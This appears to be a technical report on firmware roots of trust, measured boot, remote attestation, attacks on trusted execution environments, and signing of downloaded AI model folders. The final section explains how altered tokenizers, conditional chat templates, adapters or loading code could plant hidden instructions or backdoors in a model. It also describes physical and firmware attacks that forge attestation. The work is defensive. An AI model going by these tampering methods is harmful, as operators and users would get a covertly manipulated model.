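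Protection, one of the guidelines' three parts, means keeping unauthorised changes out. Under the 2017 draft, a signed update must be the only way to change a device's firmware, and the device must be able to refuse an older version with a known weakness. Protection also covers "critical data", such as Secure Boot policies and other settings that the device's security depends on. An administrator must authorise changes to this data, and the device must protect its factory defaults at least as well as its code. Otherwise an attacker could alter the defaults and then trigger a reset to load them.

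Detection means noticing a change that the device failed to prevent. The device must verify its firmware before running it. An attacker who compromises the firmware must not, by that alone, also gain control of the detection code or the information that code needs to recognise corruption. Kim and Spafford moved Tripwire and its database to read-only media for the same reason.

A device recovers by restoring a good copy, which it must authenticate first. Regenscheid warns of a loop in which the device restores the version that the attacker broke into, and the attacker breaks in again. The draft also forbids a device to recover its settings using a policy stored among them, since the attacker may have altered the policy too.

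The one exception to the rule about signed updates is that a person physically at the machine may install firmware without a signature check, for example to rescue a device that will not start. A button or a jumper on the circuit board can prove that someone is there, but a remote console cannot, because malware or a distant intruder could use it. The exception leaves the device open to attack by a dishonest administrator or anyone else who can touch it, so Regenscheid calls for locks and other physical security around such machines.

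According to AMI, a firmware supplier, a computer is "Protected" if its critical devices meet the protection rules, "Recoverable" if they can detect corruption and repair it, and "Resilient" if they do all of these. A buyer who reads that a server follows SP 800-193 should therefore ask which level it reaches. The final version of SP 800-193 seems softer than the draft on one point. The draft says that a device's detection mechanism "shall" be able to start a recovery, but the designers of Caliptra quote the final version as saying "should".

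### Caliptra, an open root of trust

Caliptra is a root of trust that chip makers can build into processors, graphics chips, drives and network cards for data centres. It began in the Open Compute Project, an industry group, and its hardware design and code are open to anyone. CHIPS Alliance (2024), which maintains it, released version 1.0 in March 2024. In July 2025 it added a larger subsystem that can also handle updates and recovery. The core has its own microcontroller and is expected to take up less than a square millimetre of a large chip.

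CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* specification lists twelve steps by which the ROM code verifies Caliptra's own firmware. In outline, the ROM code:

1. hashes the lists of manufacturer keys that come with the firmware and compares the result with a digest in fuses;
2. checks that the keys in use are on those lists and that no fuse marks them as revoked;
3. hashes the owner's keys and compares the result with a second digest, if the owner has set one;
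4. verifies the manufacturer's and the owner's signatures on a short header;
5. uses a digest in the header to verify a table of contents, and digests in that table to verify the two firmware images;
6. compares the firmware's security version with a minimum stored in fuses.

Only the header is signed. This is enough because the header contains a digest of the table, and the table contains a digest of each image. The table also records each image's position and size, so an attacker who rearranged the images, as Binarly did with Supermicro's, would have to change the table, which would then no longer match the digest in the header.

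Caliptra uses 48-byte digests instead of 32-byte ones. According to CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* ROM specification, the digest in fuses covers a list of four elliptic-curve keys and a list of four or 32 keys designed to resist quantum computers, depending on the algorithm. The digest takes 384 fuses, while a single 2,592-byte public key for ML-DSA, one of the two quantum-resistant algorithms, would take more than 20,000.

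Each key on the lists also has a revocation fuse. If someone steals the private half of a key, the manufacturer can blow that fuse and sign later releases with the next key. The manufacturer has to store the spare private keys separately from the one in use, because a thief could otherwise steal them all at once.

Caliptra's designers also accounted for fault attacks, and cite Buhren and Krachenfels' paper as an example of the attacks to expect. When the ROM code verifies an ML-DSA signature, it represents success and error as two 32-bit patterns that differ in every bit.

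Another fuse switches off the rollback check. CHIPS Alliance added it for computer makers that prefer to prevent rollback with a separate chip. It carries a risk, because an attacker who blew it could make the machine permanently accept old firmware again. Blowing the revocation fuses could at worst stop the machine from starting, since they only make the check stricter. Where designers have a choice, they should arrange fuses so that blowing one always makes the checks stricter.

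### When the read-only code is wrong

Storing a reference value where nobody can change it also prevents the manufacturer from correcting it. The best-known example of this problem is checkm8, which a researcher using the name axi0mX released on 27 September 2019. It exploits a flaw in the ROM code that iPhones run first. MacRumors' *Checkm8 Exploit Opens Door to Unpatchable Jailbreak* (2019) reports that it affects hundreds of millions of devices with Apple's A5 to A11 chips, including every iPhone from the 4S to the X and several iPads. An attacker who takes control of the ROM code can bypass its checks on software that loads later. Apple could fix the flaw in new chips, but not in devices it had already sold.

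The ROM also limited the attacker. In an interview quoted in Schneier's *New Unpatchable iPhone Exploit Allows Jailbreaking*, axi0mX explains that an attacker needs physical access to the phone and has to run checkm8 again each time the phone starts. At every restart, the original ROM code runs and makes its usual checks. Early reports missed this, and Malwarebytes corrected its article *New iOS exploit checkm8 allows permanent compromise of iPhones* (2019) the same day to say that "permanent" described the flaw and that the exploit did not modify the ROM.

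If Apple had put this code in rewritable flash, it could have repaired every phone with an update. But an attacker who exploited the flaw before then might have rewritten the code, kept control after each restart and blocked the update. Because the code is in ROM, the flaw lasts as long as the phone, but each attack through it ends at the next restart. ROM is probably the better choice for a phone that might be out of its owner's hands for ten minutes. It is a worse choice for equipment that has to stay in service for twenty years. MITRE, which catalogues types of software weakness, notes that replacing the product may be the only remedy for a flaw in ROM, and that the owner may not be able to afford it.

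Apple has had the same problem again. In June 2026 the security firm Paradigm Shift described usbliter8, which affects the A12 and A13 chips that followed, along with some Apple Watches. SecurityWeek reports that it combines a fault in the USB controller with a weakness in how the firmware configures the device. An attacker needs the phone in Device Firmware Update mode to use it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Unpatchable BootROM Flaw Impacts Apple A12, A13 Chips*. Apple built this mode into the ROM so that a phone's software can be reinstalled over a cable when the phone no longer starts.

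Designers can reduce the risk by keeping the ROM code short and moving complicated features to a later stage that they can update. They cannot move everything, because a device whose later stages are damaged needs intact code to recover.

Keys raise the same conflict, since Regenscheid notes that a key store that accepts updates lets a manufacturer recover from a stolen signing key but may also be easier to tamper with. If the platform key in PKfail had been fixed in ROM with no spare, PC makers could not have replaced it. Caliptra compromises by having the manufacturer choose a list of keys in advance, which it can later revoke but not add to. Neither an attacker nor the manufacturer can add a key, even if the manufacturer has used up the whole list.

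### Should the manufacturer or the owner hold the keys?

Regenscheid distinguishes authenticating an update, which is usually up to the manufacturer, from authorising its installation, which is usually up to the owner. The two conflict when an owner wants to run firmware that the manufacturer has not signed, or to refuse firmware that the manufacturer has signed.

There are good arguments for leaving the keys with the manufacturer. It knows the firmware, can fix a flaw on every device at once, and has the resources to guard a private key properly. Most owners have never managed a signing key, and one who lost theirs might be left with a machine that accepts no further updates. Manufacturer control also protects people who buy used computers. If any owner could install a key, a seller could use their own key to sign altered firmware and leave it on the machine with a valid signature.

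One argument for giving the owner control is that the manufacturer can fail. It may stop issuing updates while the device still works, and then nobody else can repair a flaw, even if they know how. It may also lose control of its key. The companies affected by PKfail were specialists who were supposed to guard keys well, and their mistake exposed hundreds of models at once, whereas an owner who loses a key endangers only their own machines. People also want to use their devices in ways the manufacturer forbids. Many iPhone owners welcomed checkm8 because it let them "jailbreak" their phones, or install software that Apple did not allow. Owners who have no legitimate way to do this have a reason to hope that such flaws stay open.

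Caliptra requires both parties to agree. Its firmware runs only if

the manufacturer's signature is valid AND the owner's signature is valid AND v ≥ m

where v and m are the firmware's security version and the stored minimum. A thief would need both private keys, and an owner can refuse an update by not signing it. But this gives the owner a veto, not full control. An owner who corrects a flaw in the open source code still cannot run the result until the manufacturer signs it, and SemiAnalysis' *Caliptra* reports that the project does not allow manufacturers to sign their own modified versions either.

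OpenTitan instead divides the firmware between the chip's maker and its owner. The maker signs the early stages, which verify the next program with the current owner's key, according to OpenTitan's *Secure Boot*. The owner can write and sign that program without permission. When the chip changes hands, either its maker or the previous owner has to endorse the new owner's key, according to *Ownership Transfer*. A thief cannot get that endorsement, but a buyer whose seller has gone out of business can get it only from the chip's maker.

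OpenTitan's division seems fairer for a large data centre, which can guard its own keys, but it is harder to recommend for a phone or home computer. A sensible default for those devices is to leave the manufacturer's key in place and let the owner add another through a deliberate physical step, such as moving a jumper inside the case. A thief or repair technician could do the same, so the device should also make the change obvious to the next user.

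If the owner has not stored a digest of its key in fuses, Caliptra takes the owner's key from the firmware image at each cold start and keeps it until the machine powers off. This lets a company sell the machine without leaving its key in the fuses. But someone who rewrites the flash can put in a different owner key, sign the manufacturer's firmware with it, and pass every check on the device. Caliptra includes the owner's key in its signed statements about itself, so another machine that has a record of the expected key can detect the substitution.

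## What is gained by keeping reference values on another machine?

A second machine can record the owner key it expects from a Caliptra device, and the same method can cover everything a computer loads. The computer reports what it loaded, and the second machine compares the report with reference values and decides what to do. An attacker who takes over the computer can still change its software, but cannot change the values on the second machine. The check works only if the report stays accurate after the takeover.

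### Measured boot

In measured boot, each component computes the digest of the next one before running it and adds that digest, called a measurement, to a register in a protected chip. On most PCs and servers, this chip is a Trusted Platform Module (TPM). Software cannot write a value of its choice into the register. It can only "extend" the register by sending the chip a measurement, and the chip then computes

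new = H(old ‖ measurement)

The register returns to zero when the machine restarts. On a healthy machine, the firmware measures the bootloader B, and the bootloader measures the kernel K:

| Step | Measurement | Register afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Restart | None | R0 = 0 |
| Firmware measures the bootloader | H(B) | R1 = H(R0 ‖ H(B)) |
| Bootloader measures the kernel | H(K) | R2 = H(R1 ‖ H(K)) |

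Suppose an attacker has replaced K with K′ and wants the register to show R2.

1. The bootloader measures K′ before running it. When the attacker's code first runs, the register therefore already holds R2′ = H(R1 ‖ H(K′)).
2. The attacker's code can only extend R2′. To get back to R2, it needs a measurement x such that H(R2′ ‖ x) = R2, which is infeasible to find. Extending the register several times doesn't help, because the last extension poses the same problem.
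3. The attacker's code could restart the machine to clear the register, but the firmware and bootloader would then run first and measure K′ again.

The code that makes the first measurement is part of the root of trust. Bosch's attack on Boot Guard bypassed this stage and left the laptop's measurements unchanged.

With measured boot, the device holds no reference value for an attacker to rewrite. But measured boot does not stop K′ from running, which Secure Boot would do.

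One register can summarise hundreds of measurements, so the device also keeps a log that lists each of them. The log can sit in ordinary memory because, if an attacker deletes the entry for K′, anyone who recomputes the register from the log gets a value that doesn't match. Linux can continue the log after start-up by hashing files as programs open them. The machine that receives the log can then apply rules to each file, such as rejecting library versions with known flaws. Unlike dbx, such a deny list does not have to fit into firmware memory, and a new entry takes effect for every device at its next report, without waiting for each owner to install it.

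### Remote attestation

Sending signed measurements to another machine is called remote attestation. RFC 9334, which the Internet Engineering Task Force published in 2023, names the roles in this process, and Imamura (2026), in *Attestable Audit*, summarises them:

| Role | Who usually has it | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | The device | Reports its measurements |
| Endorser | The hardware maker | Vouches for the device's signing key |
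| Reference value provider | The software supplier | Supplies the expected measurements |
| Verifier | A separate server | Compares the report with the expected measurements |
| Relying party | Whoever wants to use the device | Decides whether to trust it |

For example, a company may want to run a confidential AI model on someone else's servers. In NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories*, a key server releases the model's decryption key only after the machine has proved its integrity. A typical exchange has four steps:

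1. The verifier sends the device a challenge, a random number that it has never used before.
2. The device's protected chip signs the register values and the challenge with its attestation key, a private key that ordinary software cannot read.
3. The verifier checks the signature, the hardware maker's certificate and the challenge. It then recomputes the registers from the log and compares the measurements with its reference values.
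4. The verifier sends its result to the relying party, which releases or withholds the decryption key.

Without the challenge, an attacker could save a report on Monday, install K′ on Tuesday, and send Monday's report on Wednesday. Its signature would still be valid. The fresh number shows that the chip signed the report after the verifier asked for it.

The comparison and the decision happen outside the device, so clearing a pointer or skipping an instruction on the device cannot turn a failure into a pass. An attacker can stop the device from responding, but the relying party can treat no response as a failure and withhold the key.

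A good report identifies the code that the device loaded but does not show that the code is correct, as *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to AMD's technology, points out. If an attacker exploits a flaw in an approved kernel while it is running, the measurements made at start-up stay the same.

The report may also come from a different machine than the one the relying party is talking to. Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden led research on "diversion attacks", in which a client verifies a genuine server but sends its encrypted data to a compromised one. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the report to the connection, and none prevented these attacks, according to SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw*. The affected systems included the one Meta uses to process WhatsApp messages privately.

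### Who supplies the reference values?

If a program is open source and always compiles to the same bytes, the verifier's owner can build it and compute the digest. If only the finished program is public, the owner can hash that. If the supplier keeps the program secret, the owner has to accept the digest the supplier provides. As Imamura puts it, the verifier can then confirm only that something with that digest is running.

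An attacker who breaks into this supply of reference values can add the digest of K′, and every machine running K′ will pass. They can also remove the digest of K, and every healthy machine will fail. Keeping the reference values in one place makes them easier to guard, but one false entry can affect thousands of machines, whereas Hydroph0bia required the attacker to plant a certificate on each computer.

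A dishonest supplier does not even have to break in. It can put a backdoor in its own program and provide the correct digest.

Imamura proposes a way to check a program without publishing it. One protected environment compiles the source code and signs a statement linking the digest of the source to the digest of the finished program. A second environment runs security tests on the same source and signs the results. The verifier checks that both statements refer to the same source and that the device is running the program in the first statement. The build and test software has to be public; otherwise the verifier would have to trust another unexplained digest.

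Imamura's prototype produced a signed test result for a Python script. The supplier can run many tests and present only the favourable ones, so Imamura advises relying parties to specify which tests they require. Passing those tests doesn't prove that the program has no backdoor.

### The Update Framework

Suppliers usually sign their reference values, but a single signing key can be stolen or leaked, as PKfail showed. The Update Framework (TUF), an open design for distributing software updates, divides signing authority among four roles with separate keys.

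| Role | What it signs | What a thief can do with its keys alone |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The list of keys for every role | Replace all the other keys, and then approve anything |
| Targets | The digest and size of each approved file | Nothing, because clients also need a matching snapshot |
| Snapshot | The current version number of each targets list | Nothing, because clients also need a matching timestamp |
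| Timestamp | A pointer to the newest snapshot, valid for a short time | Hide new releases for a while |

A client works up from the bottom of this table. It fetches the timestamp, uses it to check the snapshot, uses the snapshot to check the targets list, and compares the downloaded file with its digest on that list. An attacker without the root keys must steal the keys for all three other roles to make clients accept a malicious file.

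The timestamp role has to sign often, perhaps every day, so its key normally stays on a server connected to the internet. An attacker who breaks into that server can keep signing the same old snapshot, which hides security fixes from clients until one of the other signatures expires. The client also stores the version numbers it has seen and rejects lower ones, which prevents rollback. The supplier can keep the targets and root keys offline, since it needs them less often.

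TUF can also require several signatures for one role. Suppose five people each hold a root key and any three must sign. If each person has a 2% chance of having their key stolen in a given year, and the thefts are independent, the chance that at least three keys are stolen is about 1 in 13,000. With a single key, the chance of theft would be 1 in 50. The real improvement is smaller if all five people keep their keys on the same kind of device, since one flaw could expose all five keys.

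If someone steals one root key, the holders of the other root keys sign a new root file that omits the stolen key. Clients accept the new file because it has enough signatures from keys listed in the old file. The first root file comes with the client software and is the trust anchor, so an attacker who replaces it before installation still controls everything that follows.

### Transparency logs

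Dividing the keys does not help if their legitimate holders approve something they shouldn't. Suppose a supplier gives most customers the digest of its genuine firmware, but gives one customer the digest of a version with a backdoor. Both digests have valid signatures, and the targeted customer sees nothing unusual.

With a transparency log, the customer's verifier refuses any reference value that is not on a public, append-only list. The supplier can still approve the backdoored version, but has to leave a public record. Imamura describes a service of this kind that records signed claims about source code, builds and policies, and returns a receipt for each. Sigstore, which some developers use to sign AI models, also keeps such a log.

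A log of a billion digests would take up 32 GB, too much for every verifier to download. Logs therefore arrange their entries in a Merkle tree, named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle. For eight entries, the log computes a digest of each, h1 to h8. It hashes neighbouring digests together in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until a single digest is left:

h12 = H(h1 ‖ h2), and likewise h34, h56 and h78

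h1234 = H(h12 ‖ h34), and likewise h5678

root = H(h1234 ‖ h5678)

The log's operator signs this root, which is unrelated to TUF's root role. To prove that entry 3 is in the log, the operator sends h4, h12 and h5678, which form an inclusion proof. The verifier computes h3 from the entry, combines it with h4 to get h34, combines h34 with h12 to get h1234, and combines h1234 with h5678. If the result matches the signed root, entry 3 is in the log. Faking an inclusion proof would require finding different data with the same digest.

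The proof needs one digest for each level of the tree, and each extra level doubles the number of entries the tree can hold. Three digests are enough for 8 entries, and 30 are enough for 2^30, or about 1.07 billion. At 32 bytes each, 30 digests take up 960 bytes.

A second kind of proof shows that the operator has only added entries. Suppose the log had six entries yesterday and has eight today. The operator sends h1234, h56 and h78, and the verifier computes both

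yesterday's root = H(h1234 ‖ h56)

today's root = H(h1234 ‖ H(h56 ‖ h78))

If one set of digests produces both of the roots that the operator signed, the first six entries are unchanged. Such a set is called a consistency proof. If the operator had altered entry 2, the digest of entries 1 to 4 (h1234) would be different, and no single set of digests would produce both roots.

A dishonest operator could still keep two logs, one for the targeted customer and one for everybody else, each with a valid root and valid proofs. To prevent this, the customer's verifier can require outside witnesses to sign the root too. Each witness stores the last root it signed and signs a new one only after checking a consistency proof between the two. An honest witness that has signed one version of the log will therefore never sign a conflicting one.

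If a verifier requires signatures from k of n witnesses, an operator with two conflicting logs needs k signatures on each, so at least 2k − n witnesses must sign both. With five witnesses and a requirement of three, one dishonest witness could be enough for the operator to get both logs accepted. Requiring four signatures means the operator needs at least three dishonest witnesses, but nobody can get a new root accepted if two witnesses are offline.

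The proofs and witnesses do not verify what an entry represents, so the digest of a backdoored program can have a valid inclusion proof and go unnoticed unless somebody looks. A supplier can watch for entries under its name that it did not make. An outside researcher can rebuild open-source programs and compare the digests, but can do little with the digest of a program whose source code is secret. The log also provides evidence for an investigation after the damage is done.

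Some security analyses of proposed logs assume that whoever checks the log is honest. Jamshidi, Nafi and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Manifest Signing and Transparency Enforcement for Secure MCP-Based LLM Pipelines*, describe a Merkle-tree log of the requests that AI models make to external tools. They tested the system with up to 50,000 requests, but assumed that the auditors and verification servers were honest.

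### Attacks on trusted execution environments

An attacker who can read out the attestation key can defeat remote attestation by signing the expected measurements together with any fresh challenge. In 2025 and 2026, researchers used extracted keys to forge reports from trusted execution environments (TEEs), and also found ways to forge reports without extracting the key.

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a computer that the processor isolates from all other software, usually by encrypting its memory. Cloud customers use TEEs to run programs on servers they don't control. The main types for servers are Intel's SGX and TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, all of which can sign attestation reports.

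WireTap and Battering RAM, two attacks on servers with DDR4 memory, became public in autumn 2025. Both use an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its slot. Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) puts the cost of the equipment at $50 to $1,000, with Battering RAM at the low end of that range. Intel acknowledged that both methods could reach SGX attestation keys. KU Leuven (2025), whose researchers helped develop Battering RAM, suggested that maintenance staff could give an attacker the necessary access and said the attack leaves no trace.

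TEE.fail extended the method to newer DDR5 memory in October 2025. In *Poster*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) built their equipment from second-hand parts for under $1,000, whereas earlier work had cited a cost of about $170,000. They needed physical access to the server, and they also modified its operating system so that the data they wanted would pass through the memory module they were watching.

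The attack exploits the fact that these processors always encrypt the same data at the same memory address to the same bytes. An attacker can therefore recognise repeated values without decrypting them. To sign a report, the processor picks a secret one-time number k and does arithmetic with it, using a table of values in memory. The researchers recorded the encrypted form of each table entry and then watched which entries the processor read back, which revealed k. In the ECDSA signature scheme, anyone who knows k for one signature can calculate the private key d:

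d = (s × k − z) / r (mod n)

Here r and s are the two numbers that make up the signature, z comes from the digest of the signed message, and n is a published constant.

Chuang and colleagues took a key from a fully updated Intel machine and used it to sign reports for software running with no protection. They also passed Nvidia's attestation for graphics processors by presenting a report from a different computer. On AMD's newest processors, they extracted signing keys from a program in a protected virtual machine, but they did not extract AMD's own attestation key.

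The DDRop attack of September 2026 forges a report without extracting any key. It uses an interposer, a board that makes the memory module silently discard selected writes. The old data remains, and the processor accepts it because it still decrypts correctly. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) lists $159 in parts for the board. An attacker needs one brief visit to install it and must control the server's software.

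On Intel TDX, the researchers used discarded writes to gain access to the control data of a virtual machine they had started themselves. They replaced its launch measurement with that of a trusted machine, and Intel's own software then signed the false value. Unlike a TPM, which keeps its registers inside the chip, TDX keeps this measurement in main memory, where encryption hides it but does not show whether it is current. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) notes that TEE.fail had to slow the memory down, whereas DDRop runs at full speed, so it is harder to notice.

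Three attacks on AMD processors need no physical access, only control of the server's software. Fabricked, which researchers at ETH Zurich published in April 2026, exploits AMD's reliance on the motherboard's firmware to lock the settings that route data to memory, even though AMD's design treats that firmware as untrusted. A malicious version skips the two calls that lock the settings and changes the routing, so the security processor's attempt to set up memory protection has no effect. The attacker can then forge reports. According to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*, the attack worked every time, and AMD has issued firmware updates. *Mior* (2026) describes a later attack from the same series, which sends the security processor's reads and writes to a device the attacker controls.

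Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, went further and extracted the secret from which AMD's EPYC Milan processors derive their attestation keys. AMD had designed these keys to survive a break-in to old firmware. Each processor has a root seed in its fuses, and firmware with security version v receives

seed(v) = the root seed after 255 − v rounds of hashing

Version 4 of the firmware can hash its seed once more to get the seed for version 3, but it cannot reverse the hash to get the seed for version 5. An attacker who takes over old firmware therefore cannot sign a report as newer firmware.

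An attacker who has the root seed can sign as any version. Shen and Qin used a flaw that AMD had disclosed in 2021 to run their own code on the security processor. They found that AMD had blocked software from reading the sensitive fuses but not from writing to them. In one of their two methods, they burned their own public key into the fuses, and the processor then accepted firmware they had signed and labelled with a high version number.

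### The vendors' replies

AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announces no mitigations for TEE.fail, because SEV-SNP is not meant to withstand physical attacks. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) likewise maintains its earlier position that such attacks are out of scope. Both companies took the same position on DDRop, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*. Nvidia acknowledged TEE.fail after the researchers reported it in June 2025, according to Cybersecurity Help's *TEE.Fail attack exposes secrets in Intel and AMD secure enclaves*.

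This position is reasonable for a customer who fears remote intruders or other customers on the same server, but it offers little to one who wants protection from the cloud company, whose staff can open the machine. De Meulemeester and colleagues also mention tampering during delivery and government-compelled access.

AMD's answer to Shen and Qin is harder to defend. An internal expert thought no action was necessary because an attacker must first exploit the older flaw. But the versioned keys exist so that verifiers can still trust new firmware after someone has broken the old version.

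Fixing the physical attacks would require new hardware. Chuang and colleagues say Intel told them that it cannot change the memory encryption in current processors with an update. An earlier version of SGX for personal computers varied the encryption with every write and resisted such attacks, but Intel discontinued it, partly for performance reasons, as Sakurai (2026) notes in *TEE Anchor*. Sakurai considers it unrealistic to wait for a robust fix.

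Guarding the data centre does not stop an attacker from buying a server, extracting its key at home, and passing the server off as a machine in the guarded building, because a verifier normally accepts a report from any genuine processor. Sakurai suggests that the verifier also check which processor signed the report. The data centre's operator signs a certificate for the unique identifier of each processor it owns, and the verifier accepts reports only from those processors. A key stolen from another processor fails because the maker's certificate ties that key to a different identifier. In Sakurai's tests on Intel machines, the extra check took about five milliseconds.

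Intel offers a similar scheme for its own processors, and AMD offers one for cloud companies. With any of these schemes, the list of approved processors becomes another reference value, which the organisation must protect and keep up to date as it buys and sells machines. Sakurai's scheme assumes that no attacker has physical access to the machines on that list, so it does not protect against a technician who installs an interposer in one of them.

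## How are downloaded model weights and their settings files verified?

Before an operator can compare an AI model with reference values kept elsewhere, someone has to decide which files make up the model. The weights take up nearly all the space in a download, but the same folder also holds small settings files and sometimes program code. An attacker who changes one of these can alter the model's behaviour without touching the main weights.

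### What a model download contains

| Part | What it does | What an attacker could do by changing it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Hold the numbers learned in training | Train in a new behaviour, such as bad advice on one subject |
| Tokenizer | Turns text into numbers and back | Make the model read one word as another |
| Chat template | Arranges the system prompt and the conversation into the text that the model receives | Add hidden instructions |
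| Generation settings | Control randomness, length and where an answer stops | Make answers erratic or cut them short |
| Adapter | Adds a small set of numbers to the weights | Change behaviour while the main weights stay the same |
| Loading code | Builds the running model from the files | Run any program on the machine |

A language model works on numbers, so the tokenizer splits text into pieces and looks up a number for each. Suppose it turns "allow" into 4217 and "deny" into 9035. If an attacker swaps the two entries, the weights still match their digest, but a system prompt that tells the model to deny refunds reaches it as an instruction to allow them.

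The chat template is a short program, usually written in the template language Jinja2. It can contain conditions, so an altered template could add an instruction only when a user mentions a certain company. Tests that never mention the company would not reveal the change.

Publishers use adapters to modify a model without distributing another full copy. If W is one table of weights, the commonest kind of adapter supplies two thin tables, B and A, and the machine uses

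W′ = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. An adapter made up of B, with 16 columns, and A, with 16 rows, holds only 131,072 numbers, or 0.8% as many, yet the product of B and A can change every number in W. Some loading software applies an adapter automatically if it finds one in the model's folder, so a check has to detect added files as well as changed ones.

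The code that loads a model is the most dangerous part, because it runs with the user's permissions. A notice published with HiddenLayer's *Dead Drops in Public* (2026) describes malicious code in the repository Open-OSS/privacy-filter on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models. The repository was among the site's most popular at the time, with over 200,000 downloads in a day.

Older formats for storing weights can contain code as well as weights. A newer format called safetensors holds only numbers and a header that describes them, so opening the file cannot run code. But safetensors has no digest of the numbers, so a file with altered weights loads normally.

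### Signing a whole folder

Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, present a format that covers all these files with one signature. They developed it at the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, and it works with any file type and any size of model. Signing and verification take five steps:

1. The publisher's tool computes a digest of every file in the folder.
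2. It lists each file's path and digest in a manifest.
3. It signs the manifest and saves the manifest and signature in a separate file, leaving the model's own files unchanged.
4. The user's tool verifies the signature, using a key or identity that the user supplies.
5. It hashes the user's copy of the files and compares the results with the signed manifest.

Let M be the signed manifest and M′ the list that the user's tool makes from the downloaded folder. The tool accepts the model only if

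the signature on M is valid AND the signer is the expected one AND M′ = M

Each part of this test stops a different attack:

| What the attacker does | Why the tool rejects the model |
|---|---|
| Alters the chat template | The template's digest in M′ differs from the one in M |
| Alters the template and corrects its digest in M | The signature on M is no longer valid |
| Does both and signs the new M with their own key | The signer is not the expected one |
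| Exchanges the names of two files | Each path in M′ now has the wrong digest |
| Adds an adapter to the folder | M′ has an entry that M lacks |

Renaming files doesn't defeat the check, because the manifest ties each digest to a path. Supermicro's digest lacked such a tie, which made Binarly's attacks possible. The user's tool also catches the added adapter, because it builds M′ from every file in the folder instead of looking up only the files named in M.

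A signature shows that the files are the ones somebody signed, so a model that already contained a backdoor when it was signed passes the check. Maruseac and colleagues plan to add information such as training data sources to the format, which would let users judge a model by more than its publisher's name.

### Whose signature counts?

A publisher can sign with an ordinary private key, with a certificate from its own company, or through Sigstore, a free public signing service. With Sigstore, the publisher doesn't have to guard a private key for years. According to Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, the publisher logs in with an existing account and receives a certificate that ties a new key to that account and lasts just long enough to sign one model. Sigstore records the signing in a transparency log, and users can still verify the signature after the certificate expires.

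There is no long-lived private key that someone could leave in a public code repository, as happened in PKfail. The risk is instead that someone takes over the account and signs as its owner, though the signature will appear in the log.

Anyone with a Google, GitHub or Microsoft account can get such a certificate. The person who uploaded Open-OSS/privacy-filter could have signed it correctly under their own name, and every digest would have matched. A valid signature is useful only if the user has specified in advance whose signature to accept. The expected identity is therefore a reference value, like a public key.

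Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), the tool that implements the format, explains that signing works with default settings but verification does not, because there are "no sensible defaults". To verify a Sigstore signature, the user must give both the signer's identity and the provider that vouches for it. Otherwise, an attacker might find a careless provider to vouch that they own someone else's email address.

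IBM's instructions for its Granite models tell users to accept a signature only if it comes from the address granite.preview@ibm.com and IBM's own login service has confirmed that address. An outsider with a Google account cannot meet either condition.

Users still need the address, which IBM publishes in its documentation. If they instead copied it from a description file in the model's own folder, an attacker who replaced the model could also replace the address, as Linux Mint's attackers replaced the digests.

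An organisation that runs a private copy of Sigstore also has to protect the configuration file that gives its users the private service's addresses and public keys. An attacker who rewrites that file can substitute their own signing service and have it issue a certificate in any name, including the one the user expects.

The identity can also belong to an automated process. Sigstore gives the example of a GitHub workflow, a script that builds and publishes software, identified by its repository, file name and branch. This is more precise than an email address, and no employee has to be logged in. However, anyone who can change the script on that branch can make it sign something else under the expected identity, so how far the signature can be trusted depends on the controls on who may edit the repository.

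IBM's command also specifies the signer but not the model or version, so an attacker could replace the whole folder with an older Granite release and its signature, and the check would pass. The format as Maruseac and colleagues describe it has no minimum version to prevent this rollback. A user can guard against it by recording the digest of the approved release's manifest and requiring the same digest later.

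### Files that the check leaves out

IBM's command makes the tool ignore .git and .gitattributes in the folder. Both belong to Git, the program many people use to download models. The .git directory stores the folder's history and Git's local settings, while .gitattributes mainly specifies which files Git should handle as large files. Sigstore's tool ignores Git's paths by default.

These exclusions are reasonable because Git's records differ between computers and software that loads a model doesn't need to read them. But the .git directory can contain scripts that Git runs automatically, so someone who can write to the user's disk could hide one there without causing the check to fail. An operator can avoid this by copying only the verified files to the server that will run the model.

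A longer list of exclusions would be riskier. If a company adapts a chat template, the check will fail, and an engineer might add the template to the ignored files so that the model will load. The tool would then report success even if an attacker changed the template. Signing the adapted folder again with the company's own key would be safer. The command that contains the exclusions also needs protection, as Supermicro's table of regions did.

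Part of the deployment configuration is outside the folder. An operator usually sets the system prompt on the server and may also override the generation settings there. An adapter may come from a different publisher, with its own signature or none. The model publisher's signature covers none of these, but the operator can put them in a folder and sign it.

### Who runs the check?

NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has signed every model it publishes in its NGC Catalog since March 2025, and calls NGC the first major model hub to offer this. IBM also signs its Granite models, but calls the feature experimental and warns that it may change. Sigstore labelled its October 2025 release of the tool "alpha", meaning an early version.

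Both companies' instructions leave it to the user to run the check. NVIDIA's instructions have four steps: install the tool, download the model and its signature, download NVIDIA's certificate, and run the verification command. Nothing in this procedure stops a user from loading the model after the second step without verifying it. The "Signed" badge in the catalogue indicates only that a signature exists, not that the copy on a user's disk matches it.

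Under NVIDIA's instructions, users download the certificate from the same NGC service that supplies the model. Verifying the model with this certificate protects a user who later receives the model from a colleague or another website. It offers much less protection against an attacker who controls NGC and could replace the certificate too. A user could reduce the risk by getting the certificate once, confirming it through another channel, and keeping it for later downloads.

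NVIDIA also advises users to check the verification tool's own digest against the expected one when they install it, since a fake tool could report every check as passed.

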